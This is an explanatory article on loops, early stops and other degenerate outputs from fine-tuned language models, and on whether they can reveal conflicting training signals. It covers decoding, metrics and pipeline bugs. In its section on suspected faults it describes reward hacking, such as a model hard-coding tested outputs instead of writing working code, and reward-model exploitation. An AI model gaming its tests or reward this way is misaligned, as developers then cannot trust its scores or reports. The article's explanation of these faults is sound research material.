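# Degenerate outputs as a diagnostic for conflicting signals in fine-tuning

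## What is a degenerate output, and when would it count as evidence?

While fine-tuning the Llama 3 language models with a method called DPO, a team at Meta saw that the models could start repeating the ends of their answers or stop abruptly. The team suspected that the training objective was sending conflicting signals by pushing the probability of the same pieces of text up and down at once.

A degenerate output is text from a language model that fails as text. It may repeat itself endlessly, break off mid-answer, turn into gibberish, or alternate between two answers without settling on one. A wrong, flattering or dangerous answer in good prose is not degenerate in this sense. Degenerate outputs are easy to spot, because a program can count repeated phrases without judging whether the answer is right, while faults in training are hard to find. If the Llama team's guess holds more widely,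 a count of degenerate outputs could serve as a warning that training signals contradict each other. That depends on how often the same symptoms have other causes, which we can judge only by knowing how these models generate text and how each kind of training affects them.

### How a model writes, and how it stops

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps:

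$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer already written. Each new token becomes part of the context for the next one, so an early error can affect everything after it.

The software stops generating when the model emits the end token (often written EOS, for "end of sequence"), which prints nothing. If the model never emits it, generation continues until it reaches a length limit. Stopping therefore depends on a prediction that the model learns from examples, as it learns spelling, and training can damage both in the same way.

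A decoding method then picks a token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, and raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, excluding very unlikely ones. The choice of method greatly affects repetition, so the same model can look sound under one setting and broken under another. In one example in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), only nucleus sampling and unrestricted sampling escaped a loop.

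### Three ways of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. For each token of an example, the training program reads off the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and adjusts the parameters to raise it:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token the model already gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this loss, and one it gave 0.1 adds 2.3. The sum normally covers only the answer. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that trainers mask out the prompt so that the model does not learn to predict users' questions. The examples can come from people or from models. To make reward-filtered data, developers have a model write several answers and use the ones with high automatic scores for SFT.

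Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to turn their comparisons into a score $r(x, y)$. The language model then writes answers of its own, and training shifts it towards those that score higher. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the objective is

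$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term penalises the model for moving away from the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the trained model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the trained model favours text that was improbable under the reference. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the model can drift into kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable. In newer training for mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer often replaces the reward model.

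Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective but drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known result: the best possible solution of the RLHF objective is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. Solving that for $r$ gives the reward as $\beta \log(p_\theta / p_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and this term cancels in any comparison of two answers to the same prompt. What remains is a loss on pairs, with $y^+$ the chosen answer and $y^-$ the rejected one:

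$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training usually starts with the two models identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, and it falls as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. According to the documentation of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a common implementation, training typically widens this gap more by making the rejected answer less likely than by making the chosen one more likely.

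### The symptoms

The exact loop is the easiest to recognise. The model repeats a short phrase word for word until it reaches the length limit. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) calls this a "tight loop". Other definitions, such as the one in *LoopGuard* (2026), also include sequences that are only "highly similar", a second kind of failure that is harder to notice.

In a loop of ideas, a model repeats the same content in different words. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, describe a small reasoning model, one that writes out long working before it answers, attempting a contest problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It repeatedly made the same mistake, reached the same contradiction and started again. On another problem, the model kept re-deriving one fact about pairs of letters, then began repeating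 a single statement. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) also found that loops of ideas came before verbatim loops. They sorted a model's sentences into 200 groups by their internal representations and tracked the sequence of groups. The sequence became periodic while the sentences still differed in wording. The verbatim loop came later, and when it began, the model's entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, fell towards zero.

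Duan and colleagues also distinguish loops of digits from loops of statements. The two need separate counts because a combined rate would not show which kind had changed. On their test of 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model fell into statement loops on 45% of problems, while an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size did so on under 1%. The reasoning model fell into digit loops on 17% of problems and the instruction-tuned model on 19%.

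An answer can also end in the wrong place, either because the model emitted the end token too soon (an early stop) or because the answer reached the length limit before the model emitted one (a cut-off). Both can leave an unfinished sentence, so they can look the same on the page. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of ending into "terminated" and "capped" responses. A cut-off isn't always a fault in the model, because a sound answer to a hard question may need more room. Raising the limit fixes that kind of cut-off, but not one caused by a loop.

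Gibberish includes broken syntax, strings of odd characters and sudden changes of language. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists repeated text, language switching and excessive special characters among the signs that a training run has gone wrong. But decoding settings alone can also produce gibberish. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* reports the effects of raising one model's repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used, without any retraining. At 1.30, 22 of 30 attempts at a programming task ran to the length limit with decaying syntax, and a stock refusal came out as "I cannot help with thus". At 1.15, the code was unaffected.

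The last kind is switching between answers, where each sentence reads well but the sequence does not make sense as a whole. Some switching is ordinary reasoning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) forced models to answer at successive points in their reasoning and counted how often the answer changed. In about half of the multiple-choice examples it never changed, and in most of the others it changed only a few times, with long stable stretches between changes. A single change is therefore normal, but endless alternation would be unusual.

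### Measuring them

Most measures of repetition count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. For example, if each word is a token, the twelve-word answer "the sky is blue because air scatters blue light more than red" contains eleven pairs of neighbouring words, all different. An answer consisting of "the sky is blue" three times in a row also contains eleven pairs, but only four distinct ones.

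| Measure | Varied answer | Looped answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 (different pairs ÷ all pairs) | 11/11 = 1 | 4/11 ≈ 0.36 |
| Repetition rate (1 − distinct-2) | 0 | 7/11 ≈ 0.64 |
| Coverage by one recurring four-word phrase | 0 | 12/12 = 1 |
| Compression ratio (toy compressor) | 12/12 = 1 | 12/5 = 2.4 |

Within a single answer, the repetition rate and distinct-n carry the same information. But researchers often compute distinct-n over many pooled answers, and a low value may then mean only that the model gives similar, sound answers to different prompts. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) measures coverage, the fraction of the text taken up by one recurring n-gram, which picks out a single dominant phrase better than a general count does. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size. The toy compressor in the table stores the phrase once and adds one instruction, as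 long as a word, to copy it twice more. Ordinary file compression exploits the same redundancy. The ratio rises as a loop gets longer. With the toy compressor, 400 words of the same phrase would still take five units, a ratio of 80.

These numbers mean little without a baseline. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, found that 43% of n-grams were repeats in a language model's greedy continuations, against 0.5% in human ones. That model was trained only to predict text, without preference data or a reward. Code and lists also repeat for good reasons, so a threshold has to be strict or a reader has to check. Pipis and colleagues count an answer as looping only if some 30-gram appears at least 20 times. If overlapping copies count, a loop with a period of four tokens must run for 106 tokens to qualify (30 for the first copy and four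 for each of the other 19), so the twelve-word example is far too short. De Negri and colleagues had a language model judge every answer that reached the limit, then checked the test answers by hand. The reviewers confirmed at least 97% of the judge's "degenerate" labels, but agreed on where the loop began in only 74% to 92% of the confirmed cases.

The easiest way to measure how answers end is to take the share that reach the length limit. The Swift and Hugging Face training libraries already log this as the "clipped ratio". If 4 of 100 answers hit the limit, the ratio is 0.04. The ratio counts healthy long answers along with loops and run-on answers, and it misses all answers that stop too early.

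A more direct measure is the probability of the end token at a natural ending, such as after the finished answer "The sky is blue." Suppose training lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.2. Under sampling, if successive endings are independent, the chance of running past five natural endings in a row rises from 1 in 100,000 to about a third ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). The opposite failure, stopping too early, depends on the end token's probability in the middle of a sentence. If it is just 0.01 at every step, about 63% of answers that should be 100 tokens long will stop early, since $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. Under greedy decoding, the model might never stop in the first case, if some other token has a probability above 0.2. In the second case it would never stop early, because a token with probability 0.01 is never the most probable one, so measuring the probability can reveal damage that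 the text does not yet show.

### The three suspected faults

Contradictory targets are training signals that require incompatible outputs in the same context, or in contexts so similar that the model treats them as the same. In SFT, these could be two examples that give opposite answers to the same factual question. In DPO, they could be a preference pair and its reverse. Two different poems written for the same request are not contradictory, because either is an acceptable response. Rafailov and colleagues mention a related case, a misconception that half of people believe. A model that accurately imitated the whole population would state the misconception in half of its answers on the subject. That would be a bad result, but every answer could still be fluent.

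Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward in ways its designers did not want. For example, a model might hard-code the outputs that the tests check for instead of writing working code. Overoptimization is training past the point where a rising proxy score stops improving true quality. The proxy is whatever the training can measure, such as a reward model's score, and true quality is what the developers care about. Lambert's textbook distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. In overoptimization, the model's proxy score improves even on new prompts, but the proxy no longer tracks true quality.

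Writers in the field use "reward hacking" and "reward overoptimization" loosely. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) applies "reward overoptimization" to nonsensical text from a model that exploits flaws in its reward model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) uses "reward hacking" for almost the same thing, unnatural language with a high score. Keeping the terms separate is more useful because they call for different evidence. Reward hacking is a kind of behaviour that a reader who knows the task can often find in a single answer, whereas overoptimization is a relation between two curves, proxy score and true quality, and can't be established from one answer.

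Each of the faults can occur without the others. SFT on opposite answers to one question has contradictory targets but no reward to hack or overoptimize. Reward hacking occurs alone if a model hard-codes its test outputs on a few programming tasks early in training while it learns to solve many others properly, because the reward is consistent and overall quality is still rising. Overoptimization could occur alone in a long training run on mathematics problems with a flawless answer checker. The model may solve more and more problems by legitimate means while getting worse at conversation, which the developers also wanted but the checker never scored.

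In practice these causes often occur together, and a contradiction between two rewards may even lead the model to a hack that satisfies both. But they need different remedies. Contradictory targets call for cleaner data or a changed loss, a hackable reward calls for a better reward, and overoptimization calls for stopping earlier or setting a tighter limit on how far the model can move from its starting point. If degenerate outputs can't be used to distinguish these causes, they may still be a useful warning, but they aren't enough for a diagnosis.

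### What "reliable" would mean

An alarm here is a rule for judging a whole training run, such as "flag the run if more than a set share of answers loop". We can measure how well it works with three numbers. Sensitivity is the share of faulty runs it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs it flags. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged runs that are faulty, which is the number that matters to someone who has just seen an alarm. It depends on sensitivity, the false-alarm rate and how common faulty runs are.

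A degenerate output, such as a loop, is evidence of a fault only if it is more frequent in runs with the fault than in runs without it, that is, if sensitivity exceeds the false-alarm rate. If the two rates are equal, seeing a loop doesn't change the odds of a fault. A run counts as "healthy" here if it lacks the specific fault being tested for, even if it has another. If loops are used to detect contradictory targets, a run that loops because of reward hacking is therefore a false alarm.

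Detecting degenerate responses is much easier than diagnosing conflicting training signals, so success at it is little evidence that degenerate outputs can reveal such conflicts. De Negri and colleagues define a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for single responses. In their data, every degenerate response ran to the 4,096-token limit, so a rule based only on length separated degenerate from healthy responses almost perfectly, without any information about how the model had been trained. Their practice of fixing the threshold on one set of data and testing it on another does apply to diagnosing conflicts. If someone instead tunes the threshold after learning which runs failed, the alarm will look more accurate than it is.

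The count also has to exclude the model's background rate of degenerate output. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), 6.8% of all generations contained degenerate text when the models wrote without a chat format, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek's models to 10.3% for the Qwen family. So a 5% loop rate after fine-tuning could be worse than before for one model and better for another. The fair comparison is with the same model before the training stage in question, using the same prompts, decoding settings and length limit.

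## Why do models loop or stop early when training signals agree?

GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model trained only to predict web text, often looped. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* describes 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens from the second-largest version. Under greedy decoding, 74% ended in a phrase repeated at least three times. With nucleus sampling, the figure was 0.4%, close to the 0.3% found in human-written text.

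Loops have a background rate unrelated to conflicting signals, and the choice of decoding method alone can change it 200-fold. But decoding explains only part of the looping. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that transcribe documents, reviews earlier work and concludes that the problem has no single root cause. Some causes lie in what a model learns even from consistent data, and others are engineering mistakes.

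### How a phrase raises its own probability

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, fed a model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded each token's probability on every pass. In their example, "I love oranges," the model first has to predict "oranges" from "I love" alone. On the second pass, the context already contains the whole sentence, so copying it is an easy way to continue. After one repetition, more than 90% of tokens were more probable than on the first pass. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions, then levelled off. This happened even with strings of random words, so it can't be explained by the sentences being natural to repeat.

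Sentences with a higher initial probability also rose in probability faster as they were repeated. This makes greedy decoding especially prone to loops, because it tends to write high-probability sentences, and each one raises the probability of its own repetition. Once a copy becomes the most probable continuation, greedy decoding picks it, and each further copy makes the next more probable. Sampling can break the loop because it occasionally picks a less likely token, which changes the context.

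Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, regard self-reinforcement as a by-product of learning to copy earlier words. Whole sentences almost never repeat back to back in human writing (0.02% of the time in the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used), but names and topic words do recur, so copying them is a good way to predict text. When Li and Lan's team hid the earlier occurrences of such words from a model, its probability for the later ones dropped noticeably.

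A few bad examples may be enough to strengthen the effect. Pipis and colleagues trained small models on a path-finding puzzle where each move either continued along the path or returned to the start. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, the probability of returning to the start rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant. In full-sized reasoning models, Duan and colleagues connect the persistence of loops to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Attention concentrates on the beginning of the text and the most recent tokens, so once the recent tokens are all repeats, the model draws mostly on the loop itself.

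Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, separate the chance of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. Let $R$ be the chance that an answer enters a loop at all, and $\rho$ the highest chance, anywhere inside the loop, of staying in it for one more token. If a loop has to last $\ell$ further tokens before it counts as one, then

$$P(\text{long loop}) \le R \cdot \rho^{\ell}$$

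If $\ell = 50$, the second factor is about 0.08 when $\rho = 0.95$ and about 0.61 when $\rho = 0.99$. Raising $\rho$ by four percentage points therefore raises the bound nearly eightfold. Any fine-tuning shifts token probabilities slightly, so an otherwise harmless change can make the loop rate jump.

Equally small differences can determine whether a model enters a loop. Lee and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of each loop in a Llama model's text with other likely candidates and let the model continue. The share of looping outputs fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding, and from 5.9% to 0.7% under nucleus sampling.

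### Repetition in the training data

Li and colleagues found that the more repetitive a model's training text, the more repetitive its output. They sorted each of several datasets by how often pairs of words recurred, cut it into six equal parts and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. The models amplified the repetition in their data more than tenfold.

The same relationship appeared in fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 2 had a repetition rate of 48%, measured on pairs of neighbouring words. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with a repetition rate of 5.5%, lowered it to 15%. Fine-tuning instead on Li and colleagues' Wikipedia-based instruction data, which had a repetition rate of 10.3%, raised it from 48% to 54%. Repetition was more than three times as high with the second dataset as with the first, although neither was built to contain contradictions.

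The two datasets differ in more than their repetition, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Li and colleagues came closer in another experiment, where they trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and randomly hid repeated phrases from its attention so that it couldn't use them to make predictions. The repetition rate of its output fell from 47% to 10%, compared with 38% when they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens. Hiding repeated phrases also made the model worse at predicting real text, as one would expect if copying is partly useful. Measuring how repetitive a dataset is takes a few lines of code, and is therefore a sensible first step for anyone who suspects a conflict in it.

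### Loops as a response to uncertainty

Models also repeat themselves when they run out of correct answers. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) tested this with lists longer than the number of correct items. One prompt began a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. Over 95 such lists, with greedy decoding, the models usually gave correct items first, then false ones, and finally repeated items already on the list.

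The most common failure depended on how strong the model was. In Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data, the small models mostly repeated themselves, while the large ones made more things up. Longer pretraining had the same effect as greater size, and instruction tuning generally did too. When the lists were about nonexistent people, the share of invented items rose from about 15% in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, and the share of repeats fell. Raising the temperature also replaced repeats with false statements and reduced the number of correct ones.

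This limits what we can infer from a loop count. Prompts that go beyond a model's knowledge will produce loops whether or not its training signals agreed. Given the same prompts, a stronger model may instead write fluent but false answers, which a loop count would miss. So if a new model loops less than its predecessor, its training signals were not necessarily more consistent.

Ivgi and colleagues studied uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. Contradictory targets would create a different kind, where the model has seen two incompatible versions of an answer. This could plausibly lead to loops too, but they did not test it.

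### Loops in reasoning models

Instruction tuning made loops rare in many chat models, but they have returned in reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues tested open reasoning models on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, with 20 attempts per problem at each of six temperatures and a limit of about 30,000 tokens. Many of these models are distilled, meaning they were trained with SFT on a larger "teacher" model's reasoning. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of attempts, and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of attempts, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B.

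If the student had learned to imitate its teacher perfectly, it would loop no more often than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute the extra loops to errors in learning. In one case, they took a student's text from just before its final loop and had the teacher continue it, also with greedy decoding. The teacher made progress without getting stuck, so the text hadn't made the loop unavoidable. Harder problems also caused more loops, with OpenThinker3-1.5B looping on 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest.

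One way for such errors to cause loops is through steps that are hard to learn. Imagine that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the correct next step with probability $1-p$ and restates an earlier fact with probability $p$. Restating is easy to imitate. The correct step depends on the problem, and the student cannot tell which of $n$ possible steps is right. The best it can do under the SFT loss is to spread the probability evenly:

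$$P(\text{restate}) = p, \qquad P(\text{each possible step}) = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the teacher moves on 70% of the time, but each possible next step has a probability of only 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore restates the fact, which has a probability of 0.3, then reaches much the same position and restates it again.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with their path-finding puzzle, in which five paths led away from a central point and the model had to pick the one that ended at a given goal. The training examples moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the trained model kept moving back and forth between the start and the central point. It reached the goal in only 5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. With shorter paths, which made the right choice easier to learn, the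 loops disappeared.

This case resembles contradictory targets because the student treats different problems as the same context, and the data contain different steps for that context. But every training example is correct, so cleaning the data would not help, though a larger model or easier examples could. A loop here therefore suggests only that the targets conflict *for this model*, not that the dataset is faulty.

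Loops can also arise where nothing is hard to learn. In another version of the puzzle, the training examples chose among the five paths at random and returned to the start after each wrong one. All five paths were acceptable choices, like two different poems for the same request. The model learned this almost exactly, but it gave some paths slightly higher probability, and these differences persisted. The most probable path was the same as on the previous visit to the central point 80% of the time. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable path, so the model went down its most frequent path almost 12 times on average and solved 44% of the puzzles, against about 99% with sampling.

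Raising the temperature hides these errors more than it fixes them. At higher temperatures, the loops mostly disappeared from the real reasoning models, but the students' answers stayed much longer than their teacher's. A loop count taken only at high temperature will therefore miss some of the damage. Reinforcement learning made little difference in the one model family where Pipis and colleagues could check. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning looped about as often as Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had some additional reinforcement learning.

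How often a model loops depends on the task as well as the model. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that Duan and colleagues tested looped on 62% of their loop-provoking problems, counting both kinds of loop, but on only 7% of the 2025 AIME with the same decoding settings. Some of their problems require hundreds of decimal places, and a long run of repeating digits can start a loop by itself. Commercial models from 2025 also looped on these problems. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%.

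| Model and task | Decoding | Share of outputs that loop | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, continuing web text | Greedy | 74% | *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* |
| The same | Nucleus sampling | 0.4% | *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* |
| A Llama model, continuing Wikipedia text | Greedy | 27% | Lee and colleagues |
| The same | Nucleus sampling | 6% | Lee and colleagues |
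| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, contest mathematics | Low temperature | 76% | Pipis and colleagues |
| QwQ-32B, contest mathematics | Low temperature | 4% | Pipis and colleagues |
| Three 7B–8B chat models, mixed prompts | Temperature 0.7 with nucleus sampling | A few percent | De Negri and colleagues |

The definitions of a loop differ from source to source, so only rows from the same source are strictly comparable. Even so, the range is too wide for any universal threshold. (De Negri and colleagues also trained classifiers on their models' internal activations, which could often warn of a loop before it began.)

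### When the most probable answer is empty

Even without conflicting training signals, a model can stop early because its most probable output is not always a good one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used a search method that is guaranteed to find a machine translation model's most probable output. For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, the most probable German translation was empty, containing only the end token.

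Much of this happens because a model multiplies token probabilities, which gives long answers low probabilities even when every word is a good choice. If a model gives each token of a 40-token translation a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.00013. An empty answer with a probability of 0.001 is more probable, although sampling would return it only about once in a thousand attempts. In Stahlberg and Byrne's test, the most probable output was empty for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) gives an example in which the empty translation ranked first and the best translation ranked tenth.

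Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that this can happen even to a perfect model, whereas Stahlberg and Byrne treated it as a serious failure of the model. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. Each good translation then has a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/20$ and each bad output $\varepsilon/10$, so the good ones remain more probable as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one third. But a scientific paper might have $2^{100}$ acceptable abstracts, and the probability of a good answer is divided among all of them. A bad output then becomes the most probable one as soon as $\varepsilon$ exceeds about $10^{-29}$, which is far below the error rate of any real dataset.

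Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the most probable answer to each prompt in language models with 7 billion parameters. This answer was empty for 71% of prompts with the original LLaMA, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of LLaMA fine-tuned on examples that always contain a full answer. Their remaining empty answers were mostly to open-ended questions, as the argument predicts, because those questions have the most good answers.

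Whether an early stop points to a training fault depends largely on the decoding method. In Stahlberg and Byrne's test, greedy decoding, which considers one token at a time, never returned an empty translation. Neither did a beam search of width 10, which keeps the ten best partial answers at each step. Wider searches come closer to finding the model's most probable output, which can be empty. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, GPT-2 stopped immediately after the prompt when the beam width was 64 or more. Early stops under a wide beam search are therefore weak evidence of a training fault, while those under greedy decoding or sampling need an explanation other than the width of the search.

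### Faults in the pipeline

When training signals agree, models often loop or stop early because of a mistake in the software around them. Such mistakes can produce every symptom that conflicting signals might, and most take minutes to rule out.

| Fault | Usual symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| End token masked as padding | Answers run on to the length limit | Print one training example and see whether its end token counts towards the loss |
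| Examples cut at the context length | Early stops, or long answers that never end | Count the examples that are exactly as long as the limit and look at their last tokens |
| Mismatched chat template | The model answers, then writes a new user question and answers that too | Compare the tokens of a training prompt with those that the serving software sends |
| Learning rate too high | Gibberish or loops, often with sudden jumps in the loss | Repeat a short run at a tenth of the rate |
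| Pruning or quantization | More loops, with accuracy almost unchanged | Run the same prompts on the uncompressed model |
| Serving bug | Stray characters, words in the wrong language or broken syntax, often on only some requests | Run the same weights and prompts on a second, simpler implementation |

The padding fault arises because many models have no padding token. Trainers process several examples at once and need this token to fill up the shorter ones, and the loss should ignore it. Developers reuse the end token instead. If the software then ignores every token of that kind, it also ignores the real end token of each answer, so the model trains on thousands of good answers without learning how to end them. Sabr Research's *Fixing EOS Token Errors*, a short troubleshooting guide, recommends reusing the end token to fix answers that run on. That is safe only if the trainer identifies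 padding by its position. If it identifies padding by the token itself, reusing the end token can cause the problem it was meant to fix.

The opposite mistake is to train on padding tokens. Pipis and colleagues did this by accident in their puzzle experiments, and although they were studying loops closely, they did not spot the fault from the loops. They had to retrain the affected models and correct an earlier version of their paper. Their main conclusions held, but some findings changed, including how strongly loops reinforced themselves in one setting.

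Cutting examples at the context length can cause two opposite symptoms, depending on whether the software adds the end token before or after cutting. If it adds the token first, the longest examples lose their endings, and the model has few examples of how a long answer stops. If it cuts first, the model learns that an answer may stop in the middle of a sentence. The second order could easily be mistaken for a conflict in the data, because some answers finish properly and others break off.

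A chat template is the fixed arrangement of special tokens that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Different model families use different tokens, and Sabr Research points out that Llama 3 and Qwen end a turn differently. A model fine-tuned with one template and served with another may emit an end token that the serving software doesn't recognise. The software then keeps generating, and the model writes another question, because that is what usually follows an answer.

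The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Too high a rate can damage abilities unrelated to the examples, including grammar and the ability to stop. The check in the table needs some care because a run with a lower rate also learns less from any contradictions in the data. Comparing the two runs at the same training loss is fairer than comparing them after the same number of steps. If the lower-rate run still produces broken text, the learning rate is probably not the cause.

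Pruning removes parts of a network so that it needs less computing power to run. When Lee and colleagues pruned a Llama model, the share of looping outputs rose from 5.9% to between 12% and 15% under nucleus sampling, depending on what they removed, and from 27% to about 63% under greedy decoding. They warn that standard measures such as accuracy can stay nearly the same while this happens. The pruned models had also been fine-tuned on Alpaca, unlike the original, so pruning was not the only difference. But Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca made Llama 2 less repetitive, so it is unlikely to explain the increase.

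Quantization could have a similar effect, since rounding the parameters shifts the token probabilities slightly, which is enough to decide between two nearly equal candidates at the start of a loop. Developers often fine-tune at full precision and deploy a quantized copy, so a fault that users notice after a new release may be absent from the full-precision model.

Serving bugs can be the most misleading, because the model is sound. In September 2025 Anthropic published a postmortem of three infrastructure bugs that had degraded its Claude models' answers over the previous weeks. One, a misconfiguration on some servers, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The bugs overlapped and affected different platforms at different rates,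 so they were hard to tell apart. Someone who saw only the text might well have suspected the latest round of training. Serving faults and training faults are harder to separate in reinforcement learning, because the model trains on text that the serving software produced, and a discrepancy between the serving and training software can damage the training as well.

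## What does supervised fine-tuning do with contradictory or reward-filtered targets?

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains many copies of a question about when a bridge opened, and 70% of the answers give 1932 while 30% give 1934. A model that fits these examples perfectly answers 1932 in 70% of samples and 1934 in the other 30%, in a normal sentence each time. The examples contradict each other, but they don't train the model to write broken text.

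### Two answers to one question

Let $q$ be the share of examples with answer A, while the rest have answer B, and let $p$ be the probability the model gives to A. If the remaining probability goes to B, the average SFT loss is

$$L(p) = -q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve, $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, is zero only at $p = q$. With $q = 0.7$, the loss there is 0.61. A model that gave A a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 1.39, because its loss on the examples with answer B would be so high. The same holds for any number of answers. As *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) points out, minimising this loss over several target answers is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the model and the target distribution, so the best fit is always the target distribution itself.

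The model generates one token at a time, so it produces one of the two answers rather than a blend. Both answers are identical up to "193", and the last digit determines which one the model produces. That year is then part of the context, and the model continues as the training examples with that year do.

Such a contradiction barely affects the training loss. In an answer of 200 tokens, a loss of 0.61 on one token adds only 0.003 to the average. The contradiction is much easier to see in repeated samples, since the chance that 20 samples all give the same year is below 0.1%. For factual questions, disagreement between samples is a more direct sign of contradictory targets than a count of loops, although a model that has never learned the year will also give varying answers.

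Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, came close to testing this prediction. They wrote short biographies of 2,000 fictional people and added a second biography for half of them, with a different university or employer. After training on both versions, GPT-2 XL gave the two facts average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41. Three newer models, with between 1 and 4 billion parameters, split their probability just as evenly. When the training data contained only one version, that version got a probability of 0.60 to 0.66 on the same prompts.

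The most probable answer sometimes depended on the wording of the prompt, which the averages don't show. Pham and colleagues phrased each prompt in five ways. In GPT-2 XL, each of the two facts was the most probable answer to at least one phrasing for about half of the people. In the other models, this was true for about two thirds. Under greedy decoding, rephrasing the question could therefore change the answer, but either answer would be a well-formed sentence.

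### Contradictions about where to stop

The mixture result also applies to the end token. Suppose all the answers to a question begin with the same sentence, but a share $s$ of them end there and the rest go on to explain. The best-fitting model emits the end token at that point with probability $s$. If $s = 0.3$, three users in ten get one sentence and the others get a paragraph. Someone who has seen the paragraph may think the short answer stopped too early, although the model has learned exactly what was in the data.

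The point where an answer stops helps identify why it stopped. Training examples that disagree about length produce stops at the ends of sentences, so a stop in the middle of a sentence must have another cause, such as training examples cut off at the context length.

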